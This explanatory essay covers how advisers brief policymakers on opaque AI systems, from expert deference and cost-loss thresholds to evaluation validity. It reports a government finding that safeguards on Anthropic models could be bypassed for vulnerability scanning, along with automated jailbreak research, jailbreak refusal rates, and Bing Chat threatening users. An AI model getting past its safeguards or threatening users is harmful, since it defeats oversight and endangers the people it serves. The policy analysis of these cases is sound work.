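# Advising policymakers on AI systems that neither they nor their experts fully understand

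## Why decision-makers depend on experts, and why AI makes it harder

Science advice means both the work of bringing scientific and technical knowledge to the people who make public policy and the institutions that do this work. Governments get it from advisory councils, specialist committees, national academies and chief scientific advisers, a post that the United States created in 1957 and Britain in 1964. Artificial intelligence is hard to advise on because the companies that build the most capable systems cannot fully explain how they reach their answers, and some of those answers now go beyond what human specialists could have worked out. Ministers and officials still have to decide whether a system may go on sale, who may use it, and what to do about the weaknesses it finds.

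The US government made one such decision on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released that week. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for all customers worldwide (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The order was based on a technical finding: officials had reportedly discovered ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The bypass let users make the models scan software for security flaws.

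Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that rival models had it too. Alex Stamos, a Stanford University cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook's parent company, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw any factual basis for the order. Both models were still off when he spoke. Later that week, on 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of users, while Fable 5 stayed off (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

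To settle this, an official in the Commerce Department would have needed to repeat the bypass and judge whether it gave attackers anything new. Repeating it is probably the easy part. Judging it takes someone who knows how attackers work, has tried the same tasks on the rival models, and can tell a real software flaw from a plausible-looking one. Nobody could have found the answer by inspecting Fable 5's internal workings.

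A decision-maker is a minister, legislator, regulator or other official who must make a choice about an AI system but cannot evaluate it directly. An adviser is the person or body that turns technical findings into something the decision-maker can act on. Both face a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not know.

### When it is rational to take an expert's word

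Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for having to accept a claim because someone else has the evidence and the skill to judge it. The term comes from John Hardwig, whose paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) opens with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, including the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat and the view that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

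Hardwig considered an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layman, B, who does not. B has not carried out the inquiry and perhaps never could. B cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. But B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, for instance by knowing that A did the sustained work the question requires. Hardwig concluded that B's belief is then rational. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would, oddly, become less rational as their society learned more.

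He went further and argued that B usually *ought* to defer, because a layman who reads up a little and overrules the expert ends up with a cruder and less tested belief. B may raise objections, and one may even be devastating, but it takes A's training to tell whether it is. A minister who asks a technical expert a hard question may therefore need another expert to judge the answer.

Hardwig allowed that a layman may rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These exceptions matter a good deal in government. Bias does less harm among peers, who can test the argument itself, than it does to a layman, who often has only the expert's character and position to go on. In the dispute of June 2026, almost everyone had a stake: Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, officials had an order to defend, and Stamos was chief product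 officer of an AI security company.

Hardwig's theory is least helpful when experts disagree. He granted that a layman who cannot rank the experts must either suspend belief or settle the matter on some basis that is not rational. An official dealing with an AI model that is already on sale cannot avoid a decision by suspending belief, because leaving the model on sale is also a choice.

Hardwig held that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim at all, since the case for it grows no stronger when B hears that A accepts it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, objected that this fits badly with the rest of Hardwig's account, in which experts constantly rely on the word of other experts. The dispute matters little for advice to governments, because B's reasons depend on A's on either view. It follows, as Hardwig said, that a chain of appeals to authority is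 sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If it doesn't, the conclusion is unsupported, even though each person along the chain may have behaved reasonably.

Such chains can be long. Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind it wanted. Many of the 99 could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Charles Arthur Willard, of the University of Louisville, argued that experts and policymakers alike depend on others in this way, and that deferring to authority is presumptively rational but also shuts down debate. Telling individuals to master the field for themselves does not solve the problem.

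### Three gaps

Hardwig described the expertise gap, where the decision-maker cannot judge the expert's reasoning. AI adds an opacity gap, because the expert cannot interpret the system's inner workings. More recently, it has added a discovery gap, where the system produces results that the expert could not have found.

Medicine and nuclear power have always had the expertise gap. Hardwig advised patients with conflicting medical opinions not to make their own diagnosis, even after some reading. Experts in both fields also sometimes work with systems they cannot fully understand or observe. Anaesthetists put patients under for more than a century without a good account of how their drugs cause unconsciousness, and the account is still incomplete. They rely on trials and long experience instead. In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A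 relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe that it had closed. No instrument directly measured how much water covered the core, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

Still, engineers had designed that valve and that core, and investigators could afterwards trace the accident part by part. They would have much less to trace in a large AI model. Its developers train it on data instead of designing each ability, and the result is a vast set of numbers whose combined effect nobody can work out by reading them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026, it judged that the model fell below the company's own risk threshold. It also acknowledged possible unforeseen risks, especially when the model was combined with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for the phased release, as O'Brien reported.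 Long experience is not much of a substitute for understanding here either, because AI companies replace their models within months, whereas an anaesthetic remains the same molecule for decades.

The discovery gap has few good parallels in the older fields. AI supplied two cases in late 2026. One was a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. The other was the findings behind AI companies' private warnings, which preceded a call by the US National Security Agency for an immediate encryption upgrade (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

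An expert who faces only the opacity gap can often still recognise a good answer. A radiologist may not know how a program spotted a tumour but can still see the tumour once the program has marked it. An expert who also faces the discovery gap may be unable to recognise a good answer, and then depends on the system roughly as the minister depends on the expert. In one respect the expert is worse off than the minister. Hardwig's layman could ask whether an expert had done the necessary work and what other specialists thought of that expert. It is much less clear what to ask about a black box, or whom to ask.

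AI makes Hardwig's condition about where a chain must end a practical matter. If a result comes with a check that people can run and have reason to trust, the chain can end at the check. If the system gives only a verdict (this compound is harmless, this network is secure) and nobody can confirm it by other means, the chain ends inside the black box. The gap also affects the search for dangers, because testers look for the harmful abilities they can think of, and those will not include a method of attack that no human has invented.

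### From the system to the decision-maker

Ministers rarely meet the people who test AI systems. A typical finding starts with the system itself and passes to a tester, who runs evaluations, meaning structured tests of what the system can do or tends to do. A synthesiser then combines many such results with expert opinion into one assessment. The adviser turns the assessment into options, and the decision-maker chooses. One body may do several of these jobs. Something can go missing at every handover:

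- Between the system and the tester, it may be access. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It had reversed that request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph. If a developer withholds a model, the institute has no pre-release findings on it for British ministers, and no amount of skill further along the chain makes up for that.
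- Between the tester and the synthesiser, the conditions of the test can drop out. A result holds for one version of a model, with certain tools, on certain tasks, and with its safeguards either on or off. Without those details, "did not break in" turns into "cannot break in".
- Between the synthesiser and the adviser, disagreement can disappear. If one expert puts the chance of serious harm at 5% and another at 60%, the average is about a third, a figure that neither of them believes.
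- Between the adviser and the decision-maker, doubt tends to go. "Probably, if an attacker already has access to the network" takes longer to say than "yes", and a minister's meeting may last ten minutes.

AI evaluations don't capture some of what decision-makers want to know. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites an analysis by Griffin and Jacobs of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation could reliably measure a system's effect on society. In their example, misinformation, a tester can measure how often a model's statements are accurate, but that doesn't show how a campaign using the model affects public opinion.

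Independent critics also rely on information passed along by others. Stamos said that he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, and had found no risk in it beyond those posed by other publicly available models. He was therefore relying to some extent on an Anthropic investor's account of what the model did.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

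Good findings can be passed on through all these handovers and still not affect a decision. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argued that three qualities explain why decision-makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. Advice is credible if its audience thinks it meets scientific and technical standards. It is relevant (their word is "salient") if it bears on the choice at hand and arrives in time to affect it. It is legitimate if the process behind it seems fair and takes account of the people with an interest in the outcome. The group restated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a work on communication in volcanic crises. The scheme is now used well beyond environmental policy. For example, *Scientific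 Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to medicine, with "quality" in place of credibility.

All three qualities are judged by the audience. Decision-makers who cannot evaluate the content judge credibility "by proxy", as Cash and colleagues put it. They look at how the experts worked, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. That is a sensible response to the expertise gap, but it means that the scheme predicts which advice people will use and is a much weaker guide to which advice is correct, since a respected body with a tidy process can be wrong. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, also complained that the concepts are "hazy" and carry a variety of meanings, which makes it harder to score an advisory body with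 them.

The most useful part of the work by Cash and colleagues is probably its account of trade-offs. Advice that falls below a threshold on any one of the qualities tends to fail, whatever its other merits. The parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which answered questions of little interest to them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

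Improving expert advice in one respect can weaken it in another. Experts who work closely with officials learn which questions matter, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the answers. Keeping their distance protects their credibility, but they may then answer questions that officials didn't ask. Including more of the affected groups makes the process fairer, but it can shift the discussion away from what the decision-maker has to decide.

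Cash and colleagues found places that had achieved this balance, but no formula for it. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of the local aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists built the model under peer review, and a local water official and a county farm adviser carried messages between the two groups. Several water districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s they saw they needed to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade their constituents.

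The order against Anthropic meets some of these criteria better than others. Its relevance is hard to dispute, since the finding concerned models customers already had. Its credibility suffered because the government at first gave Anthropic little documentation, as Siddiqui reported, and because outside experts such as Stamos rejected the grounds for the order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, attacked the legitimacy of the wider policy of deciding company by company who gets access to new models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials may have had a decent reason for saying little about the order, because a full description of a bypass would also show people how to use it. Secrecy is harder to justify for general rules, but the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August 2026 and then did not publish it, according to CBS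 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

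## Starting from the decision: what the advice is for and what would change it

An adviser can make advice much more relevant by finding out, before anyone runs a test, what the decision-maker has to choose. From a question like "Should we let the company sell this model to the public from Monday, with its present safeguards?", testers can learn which version to examine, which users to consider and how long they have. "Is this model dangerous?" is a poor starting question because almost any capable model can be dangerous or useful, depending on who uses it.

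The adviser needs to settle four things with the decision-maker at the outset:

- The choice itself, including who makes it and what the law lets them do. A minister who can only delay a release has little use for advice on how the company should redesign its model.
- The options, one of which is always to do nothing.
- The deadline. A finding that arrives after it can still feed a later review, but somebody has to schedule that review.
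- The findings that would change the choice.

In the dispute of June 2026 over Anthropic's Fable 5, an adviser could have given the official in charge at least four options, which were to leave the model on sale, give Anthropic a few days to fix the safeguards, limit the model to vetted users, or withdraw it. Withdrawal would have protected very little if the requests that got past the safeguards also worked on rival models, but the case for it would have been much stronger if attackers got something from Fable 5 that they could not get elsewhere. A detailed account of why the safeguards failed would have interested Anthropic's engineers, but it probably would not have changed the official's choice.

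Advisers can check any proposed study in the same way. Before it starts, they ask what the decision-maker would do if the result were high, and what the decision-maker would do if it were low. If the answers are the same, the study cannot help with this decision, though it may help to defend the decision later.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

Suppose a government is considering one protective measure, such as delaying a model's release, against one possible harm. Let p be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, L the loss if the harm happens, C the cost of the measure, and e the share of the loss that the measure averts.

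If the government does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still bears whatever part of the loss the measure fails to avert, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Taking p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, the probability of harm above which the measure is worth its cost. Meteorologists call this the cost–loss ratio when e = 1, and use it to work out, for instance, when a council should grit its roads.

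Suppose the measure costs 50 million and the loss would be 10 billion. If the measure averts the whole loss (e = 1), the threshold is 50 million divided by 10 billion, or 0.5%. If it averts half (e = 0.5), the threshold doubles to 1%. A minister who asks whether the harm is likely may be told, correctly, that it is very unlikely, perhaps a 2% chance, but on these figures the government should still act because 2% is above both thresholds.

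The value of e can matter as much as p, though people tend to argue about p, and e often depends on things outside the model. If attackers can switch to a competitor's product, withdrawing one model might avert only a twentieth of the loss, which would raise the threshold to 10%. Anthropic replied to the June order that rival models had the same weakness, which was in effect a claim about e.

The cost C includes the government's own spending, customers' losses, and any good the model would have done during the delay. OpenAI, for example, argues that models skilled at hacking should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If that is right, the cost of delaying such a model includes missing the flaws that defenders would have found with it.

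### What a test is worth

We can use the same arithmetic to calculate what information is worth. With the figures above and e = 1, the threshold is 0.5%. If the best estimate of p is 0.4%, which is below the threshold, the government does nothing and faces an expected loss of 40 million.

Now suppose the government could learn, before it chose, whether the harm was going to happen. In 99.6% of cases it would learn that the harm was not coming, and it would spend nothing. In the other 0.4% it would spend 50 million on the measure and avoid the loss. Its expected cost would fall from 40 million to 0.2 million, which is 0.4% of 50 million. The difference, 39.8 million, is the value of perfect information.

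Below the threshold the general formula is p(eL − C), and above it the formula is (1 − p)C. With C, L and e as before, the value changes with p like this:

| Probability of harm | Best choice without a test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Do nothing | 1.0 million |
| 0.4% | Do nothing | 39.8 million |
| 0.5% | Either | 49.75 million |
| 2% | Act | 49 million |
| 50% | Act | 25 million |
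| 90% | Act | 5 million |

Information is most useful near the threshold at which the government would change its decision. At either end of the table, the choice is already fairly clear, and a large testing programme would mostly confirm it.

The 39.8 million is the most that any test could be worth. No real test of an AI model can show whether a harm will happen, since that also depends on what people do with the model. But an imperfect test can still be worth a lot. For example, a test might flag 80% of the models that would cause the harm and wrongly flag 5% of those that would not. After a flag, p rises from 0.4% to about 6%, and the government acts. Without a flag, p falls below 0.1%, and it does nothing. On average, acting on flags costs 2.65 million and missed cases cost 8 million, for a total of 10.65 million, compared with 40 million without the test. The test is therefore worth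 about 29 million, so a government would do well to buy it for 5 million.

A weaker test might flag 60% of the harmful models and 50% of the harmless ones. A flag from it is evidence of harm, but it only raises p from 0.4% to 0.48%. That is still below 0.5%, so the government would do nothing whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision.

Harm may also occur while policymakers wait for results. If it is equally likely in every week of the coming year, each week without protection adds about 0.8 million to the expected loss, and a six-week test keeps most of its value. If most of the danger falls in the first two weeks after release, a six-week test started at release would lose most of its value, so the testers would have to start earlier.

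### When people dispute the numbers

Many experts would object that nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject any estimate of the probability of disaster from AI that matches the full range of human abilities, because there are no past data to calibrate such estimates.

Their objection is strong against quoting 0.4% as if somebody had measured it, but weaker against the threshold, which an adviser can calculate without knowing p. The adviser can then ask the simpler question of whether p is above or below 0.5%. If one expert says 5% and another says 60%, both are far above 0.5%, and the minister can act without settling their disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 5%, the decision depends on who is right, and it makes sense to spend money on narrowing the range.

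Disputes over L are harder to get around. With the same measure at e = 1, a loss of 1 billion puts the threshold at 5%, and a loss of 100 billion puts it at 0.05%. If somebody argues that the harm could be the end of humanity, L becomes so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, and the formula justifies nearly any measure against nearly any story of how that could happen. One can reply that a measure might itself raise such a risk, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful developer. But then both sides of the inequality depend on guesses, and the formula helps little.

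The formula also adds up money regardless of who loses it, so a loss to a company's shareholders counts the same as an equal loss to hospital patients. It treats a 1% chance of losing 10 billion as equal to a certain loss of 100 million, which a government might reasonably refuse to do if the larger loss would overwhelm it. And it leaves out whether a choice can be undone. A government can end a delay next month, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it.

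An adviser should therefore look early for measures that are worth taking under every plausible finding. In the formula, such a measure costs less than eL times the *lowest* probability that a serious expert would defend. If that probability is 0.01%, the loss is 10 billion and the measure averts all of it, the measure is worth taking at any cost below 1 million. Other measures are worth taking because they bring benefits even if the feared harm never comes, such as faster encryption upgrades and repairs to old software that criminals already exploit. Measures of either kind rarely remove the need for the main decision, but they let a government do something useful while the experts are still arguing.

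### The evidence dilemma

Waiting for better evidence, often sensible in other fields, is riskier with AI because the systems may change before the evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

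The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its July *Preliminary Report* that policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to decide.

The two groups largely agree on why the evidence lags. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. They also point to gaps in the science and to information that developers keep to themselves. The UN panel reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It adds that companies largely design the methods for testing their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

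The two possible mistakes in this dilemma are rarely equally serious. In the worked example, a needless measure wastes 50 million and a missing one costs 10 billion, so it makes sense to risk many needless measures. If the measure were a permanent ban on a useful medical system to prevent a minor harm, imposing it needlessly would be the worse mistake. "Acting early" can also mean anything from asking a company to register its model to outlawing the model. The dilemma is most difficult when a measure is expensive and hard to undo, and an adviser can often make it easier by finding a cheaper or more temporary version.

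The UN panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It proposed harder and more realistic tests, methods for studying what goes on inside models, and monitoring after release. These would all produce evidence sooner, but they don't determine what a government should do before that evidence arrives.

### How much evidence is enough?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is skewed.

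Part of the skew in the evidence comes from what companies publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never issued a public report on what went wrong. Some harms also get more study because they are easier to measure. A harm that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that good record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

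The tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, as Casper and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that were not disclosed in it. Those ties justify reading the article more carefully, for the reasons Hardwig gave about experts with a stake, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

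Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that produce information.

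They list 15 such rules and goals, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States each met one, by having a government institute for AI. The American position has since changed, at least at the state level. According to Bengio and colleagues, California's SB 53 now requires developers to share some information about risks.

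Bommasani and his co-authors, joined by three more colleagues, returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, this time listing several authors' outside roles. This paper is much closer to Casper's position. It acknowledges that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty, and says policymakers should not put off all action while evidence is limited. It recommends testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, more public disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith. It also recommends stronger defences against existing threats, such as more secure software, which would be useful with or without AI.

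Still, the *Science* article defends evidence as the foundation of policy and defines it broadly. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, but economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. The article argues that regulators should focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This is useful because a government that attributes the entire danger of cyberattacks to one model will set its threshold far too low.

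The two camps therefore agree on most of what a government should do first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from around the world, similarly calls for transparency and for reporting that generates evidence. The camps still disagree about costly, committal measures against harms that nobody has yet seen. The threshold formula partly supports each side. A high C raises the threshold, as Bommasani and colleagues said in 2024, but a high L lowers it, so the standard of proof should also depend on L, not only on how committal the measure is.

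Casper and colleagues seem to underestimate the burden of process rules. They describe the risk of registering a few companies unnecessarily as practically negligible, which is probably true for registration alone. But fifteen sets of requirements would take a lot of engineers' and regulators' time, and a large volume of documents can reassure officials who lack the staff to read them. Before recommending each requirement, an adviser should ask who will use the information and for which decision.

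### Triggers agreed in advance

People who cannot agree on whether a danger is coming can sometimes agree on what to do if it does. The *Science* article recommends this approach and notes that governments already use it in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. In AI, it is called an "if-then commitment", in which the developer or the government does Y if a test shows X. The parties negotiate Y before anyone knows which company it will burden.

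What happens when test results are inconclusive matters as much as where a trigger is set. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, describes some risk-management systems that impose safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. If the tests settle nothing, the release goes ahead under the first kind of system but not under the second.

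OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, provided a real example in August 2026. Its top level for cybersecurity is "Critical". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hard targets when given only a general goal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework as requiring OpenAI to respond by "halt[ing] further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

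On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first model it had put at that level. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*), and it restricted access to the strongest hacking tools (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026).

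The trigger led OpenAI to delay a valuable product on suspicion, before it had proof, and to tell the public why. But the episode also shows how such commitments can fail.

One weakness is vague wording, which doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. The response is vague too. Read literally, it lets the company resume work once it has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't built or tested them. OpenAI says it did test its protections, but its framework left the company to judge whether they were good enough. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that no established mechanism existed for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The UN panel similarly said that developers set their own thresholds without outside verification. OpenAI said that government agencies and safety groups would help test Astra, which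 is an improvement, but they would be testing against the company's own definition.

Companies can also change a threshold. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, 11 days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level. A revision can make rules stricter, and it makes sense for a company to learn from its first real case. But when a company rewrites a rule while applying it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company has improved the rule or fitted it to the product.

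A government that wants a trigger to hold should put in writing which test counts, under what conditions, who runs it, what action follows and by when, and who may grant an exception and must publish the reasons. The threshold formula suggests setting X at the result that would push the probability of harm above C/(eL), or at a somewhat lower result, since models may improve between tests. But a developer can tune a model to score just under an exact limit, and an exact list of dangers omits the ones nobody has thought of. It therefore makes sense to pair exact triggers with a general power to step in, even though that brings back some of the vagueness.

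### The adviser's part in the choice

An adviser who has helped set the options, the threshold and the triggers has already influenced the decision. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four ways of handling that influence. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular option. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the range of options and what the evidence implies for each, so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

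In the dispute over Fable 5, a pure scientist would have published a paper on how the bypass worked. An arbiter would have told the official whether the bypass also worked on rival models. An advocate would have urged the government to keep or lift the order. An honest broker would have laid out the four options and the drawbacks of each.

Pielke thought that the adviser's right role depends on the problem. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, and information about its path more or less settles what to do. In a dispute like abortion, people want different things, and more science will not resolve their disagreement. Decisions about AI often mix the two. Almost everyone wants to protect hospital records from hackers, but people differ sharply on how much commercial freedom or scientific progress they would give up to reduce the risk.

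He considered all four roles legitimate and criticized only "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. An adviser on AI can do this unintentionally, for instance by leaving out an option that seems unwise. Official reviews of the science avoid the problem by stopping at the evidence. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This protects their standing with governments that disagree with one another, but someone else then has to draw up the options.

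The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even a scientist who never gives advice has to make value judgements. If so, an adviser can't hand over the facts and leave the values to the minister, as the roles suggest. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement. Rudner's example was that we should demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

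Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. In the threshold formula, the expert likewise supplies p and the decision-maker supplies C and L. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also leaves policymakers to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves.

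Rudner had foreseen this reply. To report a probability of 0.4%, a scientist must first accept that 0.4% is the right figure, which again means deciding how much evidence is enough. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, has since shown that scientists make many such judgements before they reach the final number. In 1978, 1980 and 1990, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting more of the doubtful cases as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger.

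People who test AI models constantly have to judge doubtful cases, such as whether a break-in counts if the tester gave the model a hint, or whether a model has an ability if an attack works in three runs out of ten. OpenAI made this kind of judgement when it decided to act because it could not rule out the Critical level. A company more worried about delay could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results.

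Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but may never replace the evidence. For example, a tester may demand less proof of danger because missing a danger would be terrible, but wanting a ban does not justify reporting one that the evidence doesn't support.

In practice, Jeffrey's division of labour works tolerably well if the adviser also passes on the judgements behind the number. An adviser might tell a minister that a model broke into three of ten test networks, but into only one without hints from the testers. The minister can then say which figure matters for the decision, instead of learning months later that a tester had already chosen one.

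## Testing a system from the outside: what results show and what they leave open

A minister who hears that a model broke into three of ten test networks will probably want to know whether it could break into a hospital's network. The test may not support the claim that it could. To judge such claims, advisers use five kinds of outside evidence: scores on fixed sets of questions, attacks by experts, trials that compare people working with and without the system, simulated environments, and incidents in real use.

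### Matching the claim to the test

AI companies often test a model on something narrow and then announce something broad. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, give policymakers three steps for checking such announcements. They first decide what the claim is about, which may be something people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. Next they write the claim out in full. Then they ask whether the evidence supports it, using five questions:

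- Does the test cover all the relevant cases? (content validity)
- Do its results agree with an established measure of the same thing? (criterion validity)
- Does it measure the intended ability, and not something else, such as skill at taking tests? (construct validity)
- Would the result hold in other settings? (external validity)
- What happens when people interpret the result and act on it? (consequential validity)

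The brief applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised sciences in general, because GPQA has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. It largely fails to support the claim that the model has "graduate-level reasoning", which some developers have made on the basis of GPQA scores.

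Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and two careful advisers could disagree about how broad a claim a result supports. The method is still useful because an adviser can apply it without access to the model, using only a clear statement of the claim and an honest description of the test. Governments also have a practical reason to be careful because, according to the brief, the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models.

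### What each kind of evidence supports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make it easy to compare models. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote its own biology questions and found that the best models score far above its expert baseline of 38%. This is evidence that the models know biology, including experiment design and laboratory techniques. It doesn't show that a person using one of them could carry out a dangerous experiment, which also takes equipment, materials and practice.

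Benchmarks also need right answers that people agree on. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains that diplomacy has few of them because governments hide what they want, pursue several aims at once, and never find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. A multiple-choice test can check a limited part of a diplomat's work but not the diplomat's judgement. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy. An adviser to a foreign ministry will therefore often have no relevant score to report.

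Red-teaming means asking skilled people, or other AI systems, to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one shows only that these attackers did not find one in the time they had. This is a problem of content validity, because nobody can list all the attacks in advance. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generated ways past the safeguards of the best-defended systems then available.

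Red-team percentages are easy to misread, because a minister can't tell from a refusal rate alone how hard it would be for a determined attacker to succeed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. That was a large improvement on the 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the true figure may be much lower or higher.

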